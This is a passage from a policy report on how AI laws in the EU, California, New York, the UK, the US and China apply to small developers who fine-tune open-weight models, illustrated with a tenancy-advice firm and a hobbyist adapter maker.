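The firm is probably not a frontier developer. That term covers a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and the firm used almost none. A court might read the definition more strictly, because it refers back to the one that counts the original training run, and attribute that run to everyone who builds on the model. But the Legislature stated in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.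 The rule that counts the original run makes more sense as a way to stop a company from splitting its training into several runs that each stay below the threshold.

Even on the strict reading, the firm would face fairly light duties because of its low revenue. When it released the model, it would have to publish a website address, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A model card with these details is enough. The firm would also have to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and could not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. SB 53 also protects employees who report such risks.

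The Legislature noted in the same findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be needed.

### New York and two abandoned rules

New York's RAISE Act would have excluded small firms both as first passed and as later amended. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in compute, plus models distilled from them for more than $5 million. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, she had agreed with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, including the same $500 million revenue threshold.

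Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A Michigan bill would apply, regardless of compute, to any entity that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that compliance will get harder as more states write their own definitions. That matters for companies near the thresholds, but small developers are far below all of them.

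An earlier Californian bill, *SB 1047*, dealt with modified models much more directly. The state's Government Operations Agency would have issued regulations to update the definition of a covered model, subject to approval by a new board within the agency. The initial threshold was 10²⁶ operations and $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become responsible for a new covered model. A model fine-tuned with less would have been a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that derivatives, too, would not cause critical harm.

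SB 1047 clearly answered the question that the EU guidelines leave open. It protected small modifiers by making the upstream developer responsible for them. Opponents objected that no company can control what strangers do with published weights, so the bill would discourage open releases. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. Pho (2026) revisits this history in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

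A US Commerce Department export rule of January 2025 took a third approach. It restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, again with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but did not cover published weights. It also exempted fine-tuned versions of published models if the additional training was small compared with the original training. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

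### Is compute still a good measure?

All these laws are based on the assumption that the most capable models take the most compute. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, weakened that assumption in December 2026 by disclosing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10²⁶ operations. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has clarified that this includes the training that follows the main run. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that since Kaplan said "most", the company's largest models could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

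SB 53 counts compute from later training as well as the original training run, so a Claude model is a frontier model in California only if the total exceeds 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if any of its models exceeds that threshold. But the law requires transparency reports and incident reports for frontier models only, and just encourages developers to report incidents with other models. Some of the most capable models of 2026 may therefore fall outside the law's main duties.

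Open models trail the best closed ones by a few months. If closed models can reach the frontier with less than 10²⁶ operations, open models of similar ability probably can too, and SB 53 would then cover neither their release nor their modification. The EU's lower threshold would cover more of the releases, but its one-third rule would still exclude most modifications.

Outsiders also struggle to check the figures. Nesov estimated 3 × 10²⁶ operations for one group of Claude models but now thinks some of them took less than a third of that. This matters in California because SB 53 requires the state's technology department to review the definitions and recommend changes to legislators. The criteria in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* include whether people can tell before training begins if the law will cover them, and whether anyone besides the developer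 can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first criterion but badly on the second.

Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which indicates how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed using it to set common limits for leading companies. It would be of little use for governing modifications, because downstream developers do nearly all their work after that stage, and pretraining loss doesn't reflect anything done later.

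Lowering the compute threshold would not solve the problem either. The tenancy firm's fine-tuning is about 40 million times below California's threshold, and training an adapter for sexual deepfakes takes even less compute. Any threshold low enough to cover the adapter would also cover the firm. A compute threshold therefore cannot single out dangerous modifications, though it can still be a reasonable way to identify companies that train very large models, provided that legislators keep adjusting it.

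### No federal threshold yet

Congress had not replaced the state laws by early December 2026. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had proposed overriding state AI laws for three years. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing after the November midterm elections but thinks a federal standard could follow. Overriding the states' frontier laws would change little for small developers, because those laws already don't cover them. It would affect them far more if Congress also overrode state laws that apply regardless of a model's size.

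## Which laws bind a small developer whatever the size of the model?

Many laws apply because of what a system is for, whose data went into it or what harm it does, regardless of the computing power behind the model. Most also apply to developers of any size. The AI Act contains such rules alongside its duties on general-purpose models.

### Who is the provider of a chatbot?

A model becomes part of an AI system once somebody adds what people need to use it, such as a chat window. The provider of a system, like the provider of a model, is whoever develops it and puts it on the market under their own name. For a system, putting it into service also counts. The definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, covers free and paid systems.

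According to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, a company that modestly fine-tunes a model and offers a chatbot under its own brand is the provider of the system but not of the model. The tenancy firm's case is very close to this one, but the firm is also a deployer because it uses the chatbot in its own work.

The hobbyist uploads an adapter without any interface, so she is probably not the provider of a system. The Act also defines supply on the market as part of a commercial activity, and giving away an adapter under a pseudonym hardly counts. Her position would change if she set up a web page where visitors could generate pictures with the adapter. That page would be a system, and the definition of putting a system into service doesn't mention commerce.

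### When a use is high-risk

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems for particular uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who can get a loan. The Act's full list also includes deciding on public benefits and helping courts or dispute-resolution bodies to apply the law. Providers of such systems must manage risks, check their training data, write technical documentation, allow for human oversight and assess the systems against the Act's requirements before anyone uses them.

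The tenancy firm's chatbot gives its legal advice to tenants, so it is not high-risk. If the firm sold the chatbot to a body that rules on deposit disputes, to help that body interpret the law, the chatbot would almost certainly be high-risk, even if its weights and answers were the same.

Someone else can also turn a firm's system into a high-risk one. Under *Article 25*, in the European Commission's official consolidated text, a person becomes the provider of a high-risk system by putting their name on one, substantially modifying one, or giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. If a town council started using the tenancy firm's chatbot to decide who gets housing benefit, the council would become the provider. The firm would then have to give the council documentation, technical access and information about known failures. The firm can avoid this duty by clearly stating beforehand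 that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. It can do so with a sentence in its terms of use, which is probably the cheapest compliance measure in the Act for a small firm.

Companies already rely on such exclusions. Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that sells chatbots built on GPT-4 and rules out high-risk uses through its policy and technical measures. Unique AI, a Swiss company, paid a law firm for an opinion on its role. The law firm concluded that Unique AI was usually a distributor rather than a provider. Neither company fine-tuned its model, so their cases were simpler than the tenancy firm's. A four-person firm also can't easily afford a legal opinion.

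Article 25 requires a small developer who builds a high-risk system on open weights to have a written agreement with the model's supplier, setting out the information and technical access the developer needs. The exemption for suppliers of free, open-source tools doesn't cover suppliers of general-purpose models. Alibaba seems unlikely to negotiate such an agreement with everyone who downloads Qwen. A detailed public licence might be enough, but Article 25 doesn't state that, and a breach can now lead to a fine.

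### What the Digital Omnibus changed

That fine is one of many amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The regulation's main effect was to postpone the high-risk rules, because the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. The law firm Cooley lists the old and new dates.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Current date |
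|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks, for systems already on the market by 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
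| Ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox per country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. This exemption may help small developers less than it seems to, since many fine-tune their models again whenever they have new data or a better open-weight model comes out. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether fine-tuning a model again counts as a significant change.

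It also relaxed the AI literacy duty, which has applied to providers and deployers since February 2025. The tenancy firm must still take measures to help its staff understand the chatbot, but it no longer has to ensure that they understand it sufficiently well. An afternoon of training on the chatbot's typical mistakes would plausibly be enough.

### Telling people that it is AI

The transparency duties in Article 50 have the most immediate effect on the tenancy firm. As provider, it has to design the chatbot so that tenants know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. A line above the chat window is enough. According to the European Commission, the firm must also mark the system's outputs in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect that AI generated them.

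Text is much harder to mark than pictures. A picture file can carry a hidden pattern or a signed label, but methods for marking text usually steer the model's choice of words slightly, which leaves a faint statistical trace that is hard to detect in a short answer. Article 50 requires marking only as far as it is technically feasible, taking costs into account. How much a very small firm must do depends on the regulator, and the law firm Ropes & Gray warns that national authorities may interpret the duties differently.

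The European Commission published *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) in July. Companies that sign the code of practice on marking and labelling, finalised in June, have more certainty because they can use it to show compliance in any member state. Ropes & Gray expects companies that don't sign to face more questions.

Deployers have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes and to label unreviewed AI-written text on matters of public interest. The Act does not count people who use AI for purely personal purposes as deployers, so a stranger who downloads the hobbyist's adapter to make birthday cards has no such duty.

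### The ban on sexual deepfakes

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Cooley points out that systems already on the market get no exemption.

A provider breaks the ban if either the system is meant to make such material, or the provider lacks reasonable safeguards and such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can get without "significant technical modification". The European Union lists filters, refusal training, cleaned training data and ways to report abuse as possible safeguards. It adds that what a provider must do about reported misuse depends on how it released the system, for example as open source. A provider who has published the weights can at most release a safer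 version.

A small developer who offers a general image generator with no filter could well breach the ban, whatever the generator's purpose. It is less clear whether the ban covers the deepfake adapters, for which the case for acting is strongest. The ban applies to AI systems, and an adapter on its own is probably not one, for the same reason that protects the hobbyist. But a regulator could argue that an adapter made to undress one particular woman has no use except as part of a prohibited system. The ban is too new for regulators or courts to have settled this.

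The ban on use also has a gap, because it covers deployers who use a system to make such material, and the definition of a deployer excludes personal use. Somebody who makes fake nudes of a classmate at home is therefore probably outside the AI Act, which leaves the case to criminal law. A separate EU directive requires member states to criminalise sharing such pictures by June 2027, but it doesn't require them to criminalise making the pictures in private.

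### Relief for open source and small firms

The AI Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, fall under a prohibition or have transparency duties (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Nearly all the Act's duties on systems are in those three groups, so the exemption removes very little. The tenancy firm could not use it anyway, because although the firm builds on an open model, it doesn't release its own system.

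Small firms get more help from the limits on fines. For a large company, the maximum is a fixed amount or a percentage of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small or medium-sized company, it is whichever is lower, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*.

| Breach | Maximum for a large company | Maximum for the tenancy firm |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% of turnover | €21,000 |
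| Most other duties, including marking | €15 million or 3% | €9,000 |
| Misleading information to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% | €3,000 |

The percentages apply only to businesses. Read literally, the law allows a private person with no turnover to be fined the full €35 million for a prohibited practice, although any penalty must be proportionate.

Most of the other relief concerns high-risk systems, which few small developers have. Small firms may use a simplified form for technical documentation, and the Omnibus extended the simpler quality-management rules from the smallest companies to most small and medium-sized ones. These measures will matter from December 2027.

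More small developers can use regulatory sandboxes, in which a developer tests a system under an authority's supervision before launch. The Omnibus allows the European Commission's AI Office to set up a sandbox for the whole EU, with priority for small firms. But this sandbox is only for systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those whose provider also made the underlying model and those built into very large online platforms. A small firm that builds on somebody else's open weights will normally have to apply to a national sandbox instead.

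Enforcement follows the same division. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and the systems reserved to it, and national market surveillance authorities supervise the rest, including the tenancy firm's chatbot. So the AI Office, which knows most about general-purpose models, will rarely deal with the small developers who modify them.

### Data protection, product liability and cybersecurity

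The GDPR applied to the tenancy firm as soon as it decided to reuse its old correspondence. Tenants gave their names and addresses to get advice, so the firm needs a legal basis for training a model on those details and must show that this purpose is compatible with the original one. It must also tell tenants about the new use and respond when they ask for their data or want it deleted. Some letters probably mention illness or disability, and the GDPR protects health information more strictly.

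Deletion is the hardest part. The firm can easily remove a tenant from its files, but fine-tuning may have left traces of her address in the weights. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, took the view in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant. The simplest solution is to replace the names and addresses before training, since the chatbot doesn't need them to explain how much notice a landlord must give.

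The GDPR does not apply to the hobbyist's forty pictures if they show only landscapes. If they show identifiable people, she can't rely on its exemption for household activities once she publishes the adapter, at least if somebody can recover those people's likenesses from it. The EU's Court of Justice decided in the 2003 *Lindqvist* case that the exemption does not cover publication on the open internet.

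The revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. The damage has to be death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), or loss of private property or data. A tenant who loses a deposit because of bad advice has lost only money, so she would have to sue under ordinary national law. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm herself is more likely to lead to a claim under the directive. Someone who substantially modifies a product can be liable as its manufacturer, and small firms have no exemption from claims by victims. Free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, which should protect the hobbyist if her licence qualifies.

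The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, such as apps and connected devices. Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026, and the main duties begin in December 2027. The Act mostly doesn't cover a chatbot that runs on the tenancy firm's own website, but it would cover a downloadable app containing the model. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, praises the Act's treatment of open source as an example of matching duties to what each party knows and controls. The Act largely excludes free software supplied non-commercially and has a lighter regime for "stewards", organisations that give sustained support to open-source projects meant for commercial use. Stewards need a security policy and must cooperate with authorities, but they don't face fines. The hobbyist doesn't need to be a steward, and she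 couldn't be one because only organisations qualify.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices by businesses of any size. One of its cases involved DoNotPay, whose product was much like the tenancy firm's. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the product's answers were as good as a human lawyer's. In early 2025 the FTC finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. The tenancy firm would be much safer if it described its chatbot modestly and kept the results of its own tests.

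The UK has similar rules. Since April 2025, its Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies, without going to court, for misleading consumers. The maximum fine is £300,000 or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A false claim about a chatbot could therefore cost a very small firm far more than a breach of the AI Act.

Some American states regulate chatbots that act as friends or partners. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind known minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York has a similar law, which its attorney general enforces. Both laws apply whatever the size of the model or the company. A developer working alone who fine-tunes a small model to play a girlfriend and runs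 it as an app has these duties. The tenancy firm does not, because its chatbot only answers questions about renting.

The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, websites that host users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This includes a small developer's site if it has a public gallery of users' pictures. The act doesn't regulate tools, so it applies to the maker of an adapter only if they also publish images.

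The British offence on child abuse imagery applies to small developers whatever the size of the model. The government proposed it in its Crime and Policing Bill of 2025, with a maximum of five years in prison for making, adapting, possessing or supplying something made or adapted to generate such images. The offence covers information in electronic form, so it fits an adapter much better than the AI Act's ban on "systems" does. Unlike a compute threshold, it applies equally to a 15-minute fine-tune and a year of training. The hobbyist does not commit the offence as long as her adapter is really for a drawing style.

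Because making an abuse image is a crime, a developer can't test whether a model will produce one by trying it. The British government has proposed letting authorised organisations run these tests. The European Union also allows for safety testing, but only where national law recognises a defence. Small developers will mostly have to rely on tests by others.

### China

China regulates AI services offered to the public more closely than published weights. Under rules in force since August 2023, anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must take responsibility for the content. If the service could influence public opinion, a criterion regulators interpret broadly, the provider must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Apps that only call a model already on file have a lighter registration procedure, but a firm that fine-tunes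 the model may not qualify. Since September 2025, providers have had to add visible labels and hidden metadata to AI-generated content.

A Chinese version of the tenancy firm would therefore need to deal with the regulator before launch, which the AI Act doesn't require of the European firm. The 2023 rules don't cover research or internal use that never reaches the public.

According to Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), China's government has not decided how far to restrict the release of weights. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing, but also for security and control. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a clampdown, because the authorities already monitor the platforms dissidents would need. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seem a more likely trigger. A clampdown would affect small developers elsewhere,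 since so many build on Qwen and DeepSeek. They could keep the weights they already have but might get no new ones.

### The two cases side by side

The table assumes that the firm serves tenants in each place and that the hobbyist only uploads her adapter.

| Law | What triggers it | Tenancy firm | Hobbyist | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, transparency and literacy | Providing a chatbot or generator; literacy applies to any AI system | Yes | Probably not | National market surveillance authority |
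| AI Act, high-risk rules | A use on the Act's list or in a regulated product | No, unless the purpose changes | No | Mostly national authorities, from December 2027 |
| AI Act, sexual deepfake ban | A system made for such images, or one without reasonable safeguards | No | No | Mostly national authorities |
| GDPR | Personal data in training or use | Yes | Only if the pictures show identifiable people | Data protection authority |
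| Product Liability Directive | A defect that causes injury or loss of private property or data | Possibly, but not for lost money | Probably exempt | Courts, when a victim sues |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Commercial supply of a digital product | Only if it sells an app | No | National market surveillance authority |
| US and UK consumer law | Misleading or unfair business practice | Yes | No | FTC and US states; Competition and Markets Authority |
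| State companion-chatbot laws | Running a chatbot that acts as a companion | No | No | Users in California; attorney general in New York |
| Take It Down Act | Publishing intimate images without consent, or hosting users' content | No | No | Federal prosecutors; FTC for websites |
| UK offence on abuse-image generators | A tool made or adapted for such images | No | No | Police and prosecutors |
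| China's rules on generative AI | A service offered to the public | Yes | Probably not | Cyberspace Administration of China |

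## What happened when California removed its size threshold?

Most of the laws in that table never had a size threshold. California's AI Transparency Act had one until September 2026, when the state removed it and extended a duty written for large companies to everyone.

The act requires developers to mark AI-generated pictures, video and audio so that people can check where they came from. It began as a 2024 bill, SB 942, which covered only systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. Those rules took effect on 2 August 2026. On 30 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1000, which removed the threshold with immediate effect. The act now covers any person who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state, according to the final text reproduced by CalMatters (2026), a news organisation that tracks Californian bills.

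Anyone who uploads a complete image model to a public hub is probably covered, because people in California can download it. The developer doesn't have to be a company, charge money or live in the state.

### Why the threshold went

*California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of the bill by the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, explains that removing the threshold would extend the duties to people who download and modify open-source systems. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, argued that current marking standards cost little compared with developing a model. That is true for a company that has spent millions on training, but the hobbyist made her adapter in an evening and paid only for some electricity, so almost any compliance cost is large by comparison.

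Hardly anyone fought the change. The Assembly passed the bill by 72 votes to 0, and no senator voted against the final version. CalMatters' list of organisations that took a position includes a technology trade group and several transparency campaigners, but no group that specifically represents hobbyists. Disability Rights California warned that marks on synthetic speech could reveal that a speaker has a disability. Legislators responded by exempting systems designed mainly as assistive technology until 2029.

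### The hidden mark and the checking tool

The main duty is to include a latent disclosure, a machine-readable mark, in any image, video or audio that the system creates or alters. The mark must give, directly or through a link to a permanent web page, the developer's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. Cropping, resizing, changing colours and a few other minor edits don't trigger the duty.

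The developer must also offer a free tool that lets people check whether a file came from the system. The tool must accept uploads and web links and allow other software to use it automatically. Running such a service indefinitely would be unrealistic for most small developers, but SB 1000 lets them direct users to someone else's tool. That tool must read the developer's marks and be easy for users to reach from the system's interface.

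SB 942 also required developers to offer users a visible label. SB 1000 dropped this requirement, partly because such labels are easy to fake.

The act does not require providers to mark text, which is all the tenancy firm's chatbot produces. But the firm is a covered provider if Californians can use the chatbot. Read literally, the act then requires it to provide a tool for checking pictures, video and audio, even though the chatbot cannot make them. This looks like an oversight, and it is hard to imagine anyone suing over it.

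The act requires a disclosure to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", which current technology can't reliably achieve. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concedes in *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) that common screenshot tools, compression software and image editors can strip watermarks relatively easily. WITNESS (2026), an organisation that helps people document human rights abuses on video, describes a similar weakness in Content Credentials, the leading system of signed labels. The signature depends on the exact contents of the file, so cropping a picture breaks it. Editing software can attach a new label that links back to the old one, but often doesn't. WITNESS asked legislators to require such replacement labels after minor edits, but they did not.

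The duty therefore depends heavily on its opening condition, "to the extent it is technically feasible". A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can at least mark every file before the user receives it, but someone who publishes weights cannot, because whoever downloads them controls the software that runs them and can delete the marking step within hours.

This leaves two ways to read the act. If a determined user can remove any mark, the publisher of an open-weight model may have no duty to include one. Or the publisher must include the best mark available, even if others can remove it. The second reading fits the phrase "to the extent" better, and it would at least preserve the marks in pictures made by people who have no reason to remove them. Reading the act as a ban on publishing image models would make the feasibility clause pointless.

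Users who remove marks may face a separate law. Newsom signed a ban on deleting digital watermarks on the same day as SB 1000, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

### Five thousand dollars a day

A violation costs $5,000, and for developers each day counts as a new violation. Only the state's Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue, and they recover their legal costs if they win. A developer who falsely presents a system as assistive technology faces $50,000 a day until 2029.

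These amounts are fixed, with no reduction for individuals or small firms. A month of non-compliance adds up to $150,000. The EU caps the fine for failing to mark AI output at €9,000 for a firm the size of the tenancy firm. A Californian firm with the same turnover would owe more than that after three days of running an unmarked image generator.

Few small developers are likely to receive such a bill. The Assembly's Appropriations Committee expected enforcement to cause the state's Department of Justice only "potential minor costs", which suggests it did not foresee hundreds of lawsuits against people with one model each. But a developer who wants to obey the law can't rely on lawsuits being rare, and a public lawyer who does sue has a powerful threat to use in settlement talks.

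### The fight over licences

The public argument about SB 1000 was about what upstream developers must do when someone else removes the marks. SB 942 already had a clause on this, but it affected only developers above the user threshold. Without the threshold, the clause would apply to anyone who publishes a model under a licence, so its wording mattered to many more people.

| Version | Deadline after discovering a breach | What the developer must do |
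|---|---|---|
| SB 942 (2024) | 96 hours | Revoke the licence |
| SB 1000, March 2026 draft | 48 hours | Revoke the licence |
| SB 1000, June 2026 draft | 72 hours | Terminate an identifiable licensee's permission |
| SB 1000 as enacted | 72 hours | Terminate the permission or notify the licensee |

In June, GitHub announced that it had joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs in asking for changes. It argued that open-source licences are meant to be permanent and irrevocable because people who build on software need to know that nobody can withdraw it. GitHub also said revocation was unnecessary because the act already applied directly to developers who modify and deploy AI systems. It preferred the EU's code of practice on marking, under which open-source developers can simply inform users of good practice in their documentation.

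GitHub argued that upstream developers should be relieved of obligations because downstream developers were covered directly. In its announcement, it did not object to removing the size threshold, although many of the people newly covered keep their projects on GitHub or Hugging Face.

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, rejected the coalition's case. On its behalf, Kühn (2026) argued in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* that the widely used AI systems aren't open source, and that the coalition had not named one whose release the law would prevent. Kühn also argued that permissive licences such as MIT let people who redistribute software add their own conditions, so a developer could add the termination clause that California wanted. Kühn added that the General Public License (GPL), which requires people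 who distribute modified versions to keep them free, already ends for anyone who breaks its terms.

The first argument works against ChatGPT and similar services, but it is weaker against open-weight models. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *California AI Transparency Act amendment under consideration in SB 1000*, a template letter for supporters, claims only that no coalition member releases an "end-to-end" system under an open-source licence. Open-weight models usually aren't released that way either, but their weights can still carry an ordinary open-source licence, as with an image model that Black Forest Labs released under Apache 2.0. Whether anyone can revoke that licence doesn't depend on how open the rest of the system is.

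Kühn is right that developers can add conditions to future releases, but they can't add them to copies people already have. A licence that ends when the user removes a watermark also gives the user less certainty than plain MIT. The argument about the GPL supports the coalition more than Kühn admits. Removing a watermark does not in itself breach the GPL, which gives people the right to modify software. Kühn answers that if the law and the licence conflicted, the GPL would require everyone in the chain to stop distributing the work. That is legally consistent, but it is also the disruption GitHub feared.

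The coalition exaggerated too. By June, the draft applied only when a developer actually knew of a breach by an identifiable licensee, and it required no monitoring. Most people who publish weights never learn who removed a mark, so they would not have met that condition.

WITNESS sided with the Conservancy on 17 August and asked legislators to keep termination. It argued that once licensees have removed the marks, termination is the only way to stop them from carrying on. But now that the threshold is gone, a licensee that offers the altered system to the public is a covered provider, and the Attorney General can sue without anyone terminating a licence. Termination would add most when people keep an altered system to themselves, but the upstream developer would rarely find out about those cases.

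Four days later, legislators amended the bill. Under the enacted version, a developer who licenses a system must tell the licensee about the act's duties. If the developer later learns that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the developer has 72 hours to either end that licensee's permission or send the licensee a notice. A licensee who receives a notice has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using and distributing it, and to report back. If the licensee doesn't report back, or reports having done neither, the developer must inform the Attorney General. The developer still has no duty to monitor anyone.

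A developer with an irrevocable licence can now comply by sending notices. The licence stays valid, and the act itself requires users to repair the system or stop using it. This gave GitHub's coalition much of what it wanted, although having to report people to the Attorney General is much more demanding than adding a paragraph to the documentation.

The August amendment also made two less-noticed changes. Lawsuits filed under the old rules can't continue if the conduct is legal under the new ones. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that an exemption that had included television, streaming, films and "interactive experiences" now covers only video games without user-generated content. A two-person studio that makes an interactive film with generated scenes may therefore have lost its exemption when the size threshold was removed.

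### What does a model hub have to know?

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) also regulates the websites where small developers publish their work. From 1 January 2027, a platform that offers source code or model weights for download must not "knowingly make available" a generative AI system that doesn't place the disclosures the act requires. This rule has no size threshold either, so it covers a university's download page as well as Hugging Face.

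SB 1000 did not change the wording of this rule but greatly expanded its effect. While the threshold existed, the rule arguably covered only the models on a hub that came from the few developers above it, whereas it now covers any image, video or audio model there.

The word "knowingly" makes the rule bearable for a hub with three million models, because the hub isn't liable for a faulty model it doesn't know about. But the act doesn't define the word. A hub presumably knows about a model once its staff have read a credible complaint. It is less clear whether the hub knows if an automated scan flags the model, or if the model card openly states that the marks are gone but no employee has read it. The act also has no complaints procedure and no deadline for removing a model.

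The knowledge requirement gives hubs a reason not to test their image models for marks. A hub that tests will learn which models lack marks, and must then remove those models or risk a penalty. It can avoid that choice by not testing, at least until a court decides that deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge.

An image model's weights typically produce only the picture, and separate software adds any mark, so the same weights may produce marked pictures in one program and unmarked ones in another. If a system that "does not place disclosures" includes weights without marking software, hubs already know that a large share of their image models don't comply. A court would probably avoid that result, perhaps by asking whether the developer supplied suitable software or instructions with the weights.

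The penalty for model hubs is also uncertain, because the clause that counts each day as a new violation lists developers, large online platforms and makers of recording devices, but not hubs. If a court counted each model as one violation, knowingly hosting a thousand unmarked models would cost $5 million.

In response, a cautious hub might ask uploaders to declare that their models comply, or block certain downloads in California. Either would take much less work than checking models one by one. But a declaration would be weak evidence of compliance, because many uploaders would tick the box without knowing what a latent disclosure is.

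### The hobbyist's adapter

The hobbyist can't be sure that the act applies to her. It defines a generative AI system as something that can generate content, and her adapter generates nothing until someone combines it with an image model. Read literally, the act doesn't cover her, because she has produced only a component. But legislators wanted to cover people who modify open models, and adapters are one of the most common ways to do that. If she merged the adapter into the base model and uploaded the result, she would almost certainly be covered, even though users would get the same pictures. Under the literal reading, developers could therefore avoid the act by uploading only the adapter.

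If the act does apply to the hobbyist who draws landscapes, each picture made with her adapter should carry "the name of the covered provider", which could mean her, the company that made the base model, or both. She publishes under a pseudonym, and the act doesn't specify whether that is enough. If it isn't, she may have to put her legal name in every picture that strangers make with the adapter.

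She also can't insert the mark herself, because her users choose the program that runs the model and saves the picture. She can only recommend a program that adds marks. Users should also be able to reach the checking tool through her system's interface, but she doesn't have one. A link in the model card is probably the nearest equivalent.

The licence rules are easier to follow as long as users comply, because she can tell them about their duties in a sentence on the download page. But if a commenter points out that a named user has published a version with the marks removed, she has 72 hours to act. She breaks the law if she misses that deadline, even if she is on holiday.

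She could, for free, choose a base model whose usual software adds marks, leave that software unchanged, and add the link and the notice to her three-line description. These steps may well be enough if courts accept that a publisher of weights need only do what is feasible. The Attorney General could settle much of the uncertainty by publishing guidance on adapters, pseudonyms and bare weights. Without such guidance, she will probably first encounter the act as a new checkbox on the hub's upload page.

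## Could small firms comply with the GDPR, and what did it cost them?

The GDPR has applied to organisations of nearly every size since May 2018, so researchers have had time to study how small ones cope, whereas California's duty to mark pictures has applied to individuals for only two months. The economist Jiménez Hernández estimates that the GDPR affects over 20 million firms.

The GDPR places much the same duties on a four-person firm as on a bank. Besides the duties described for the tenancy firm, such as having a legal basis and answering requests for deletion (normally within a month), an organisation must keep personal data secure, report within 72 hours any breach that puts people at risk, and be able to prove that it complies. It must also write an impact assessment for riskier uses, and some organisations must have a data protection officer.

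### What small firms understood, and what they lacked

Sirur, Nurse and Webb (2018), in *Are we there yet?*, interviewed twelve people about complying with the GDPR around the time it took effect. Most were senior executives, and their organisations ranged from two Fortune 500 companies and a university to several small technology firms. The large organisations and the small firms that sold security or privacy services found compliance laborious but manageable. Other small firms struggled to comply to their own satisfaction.

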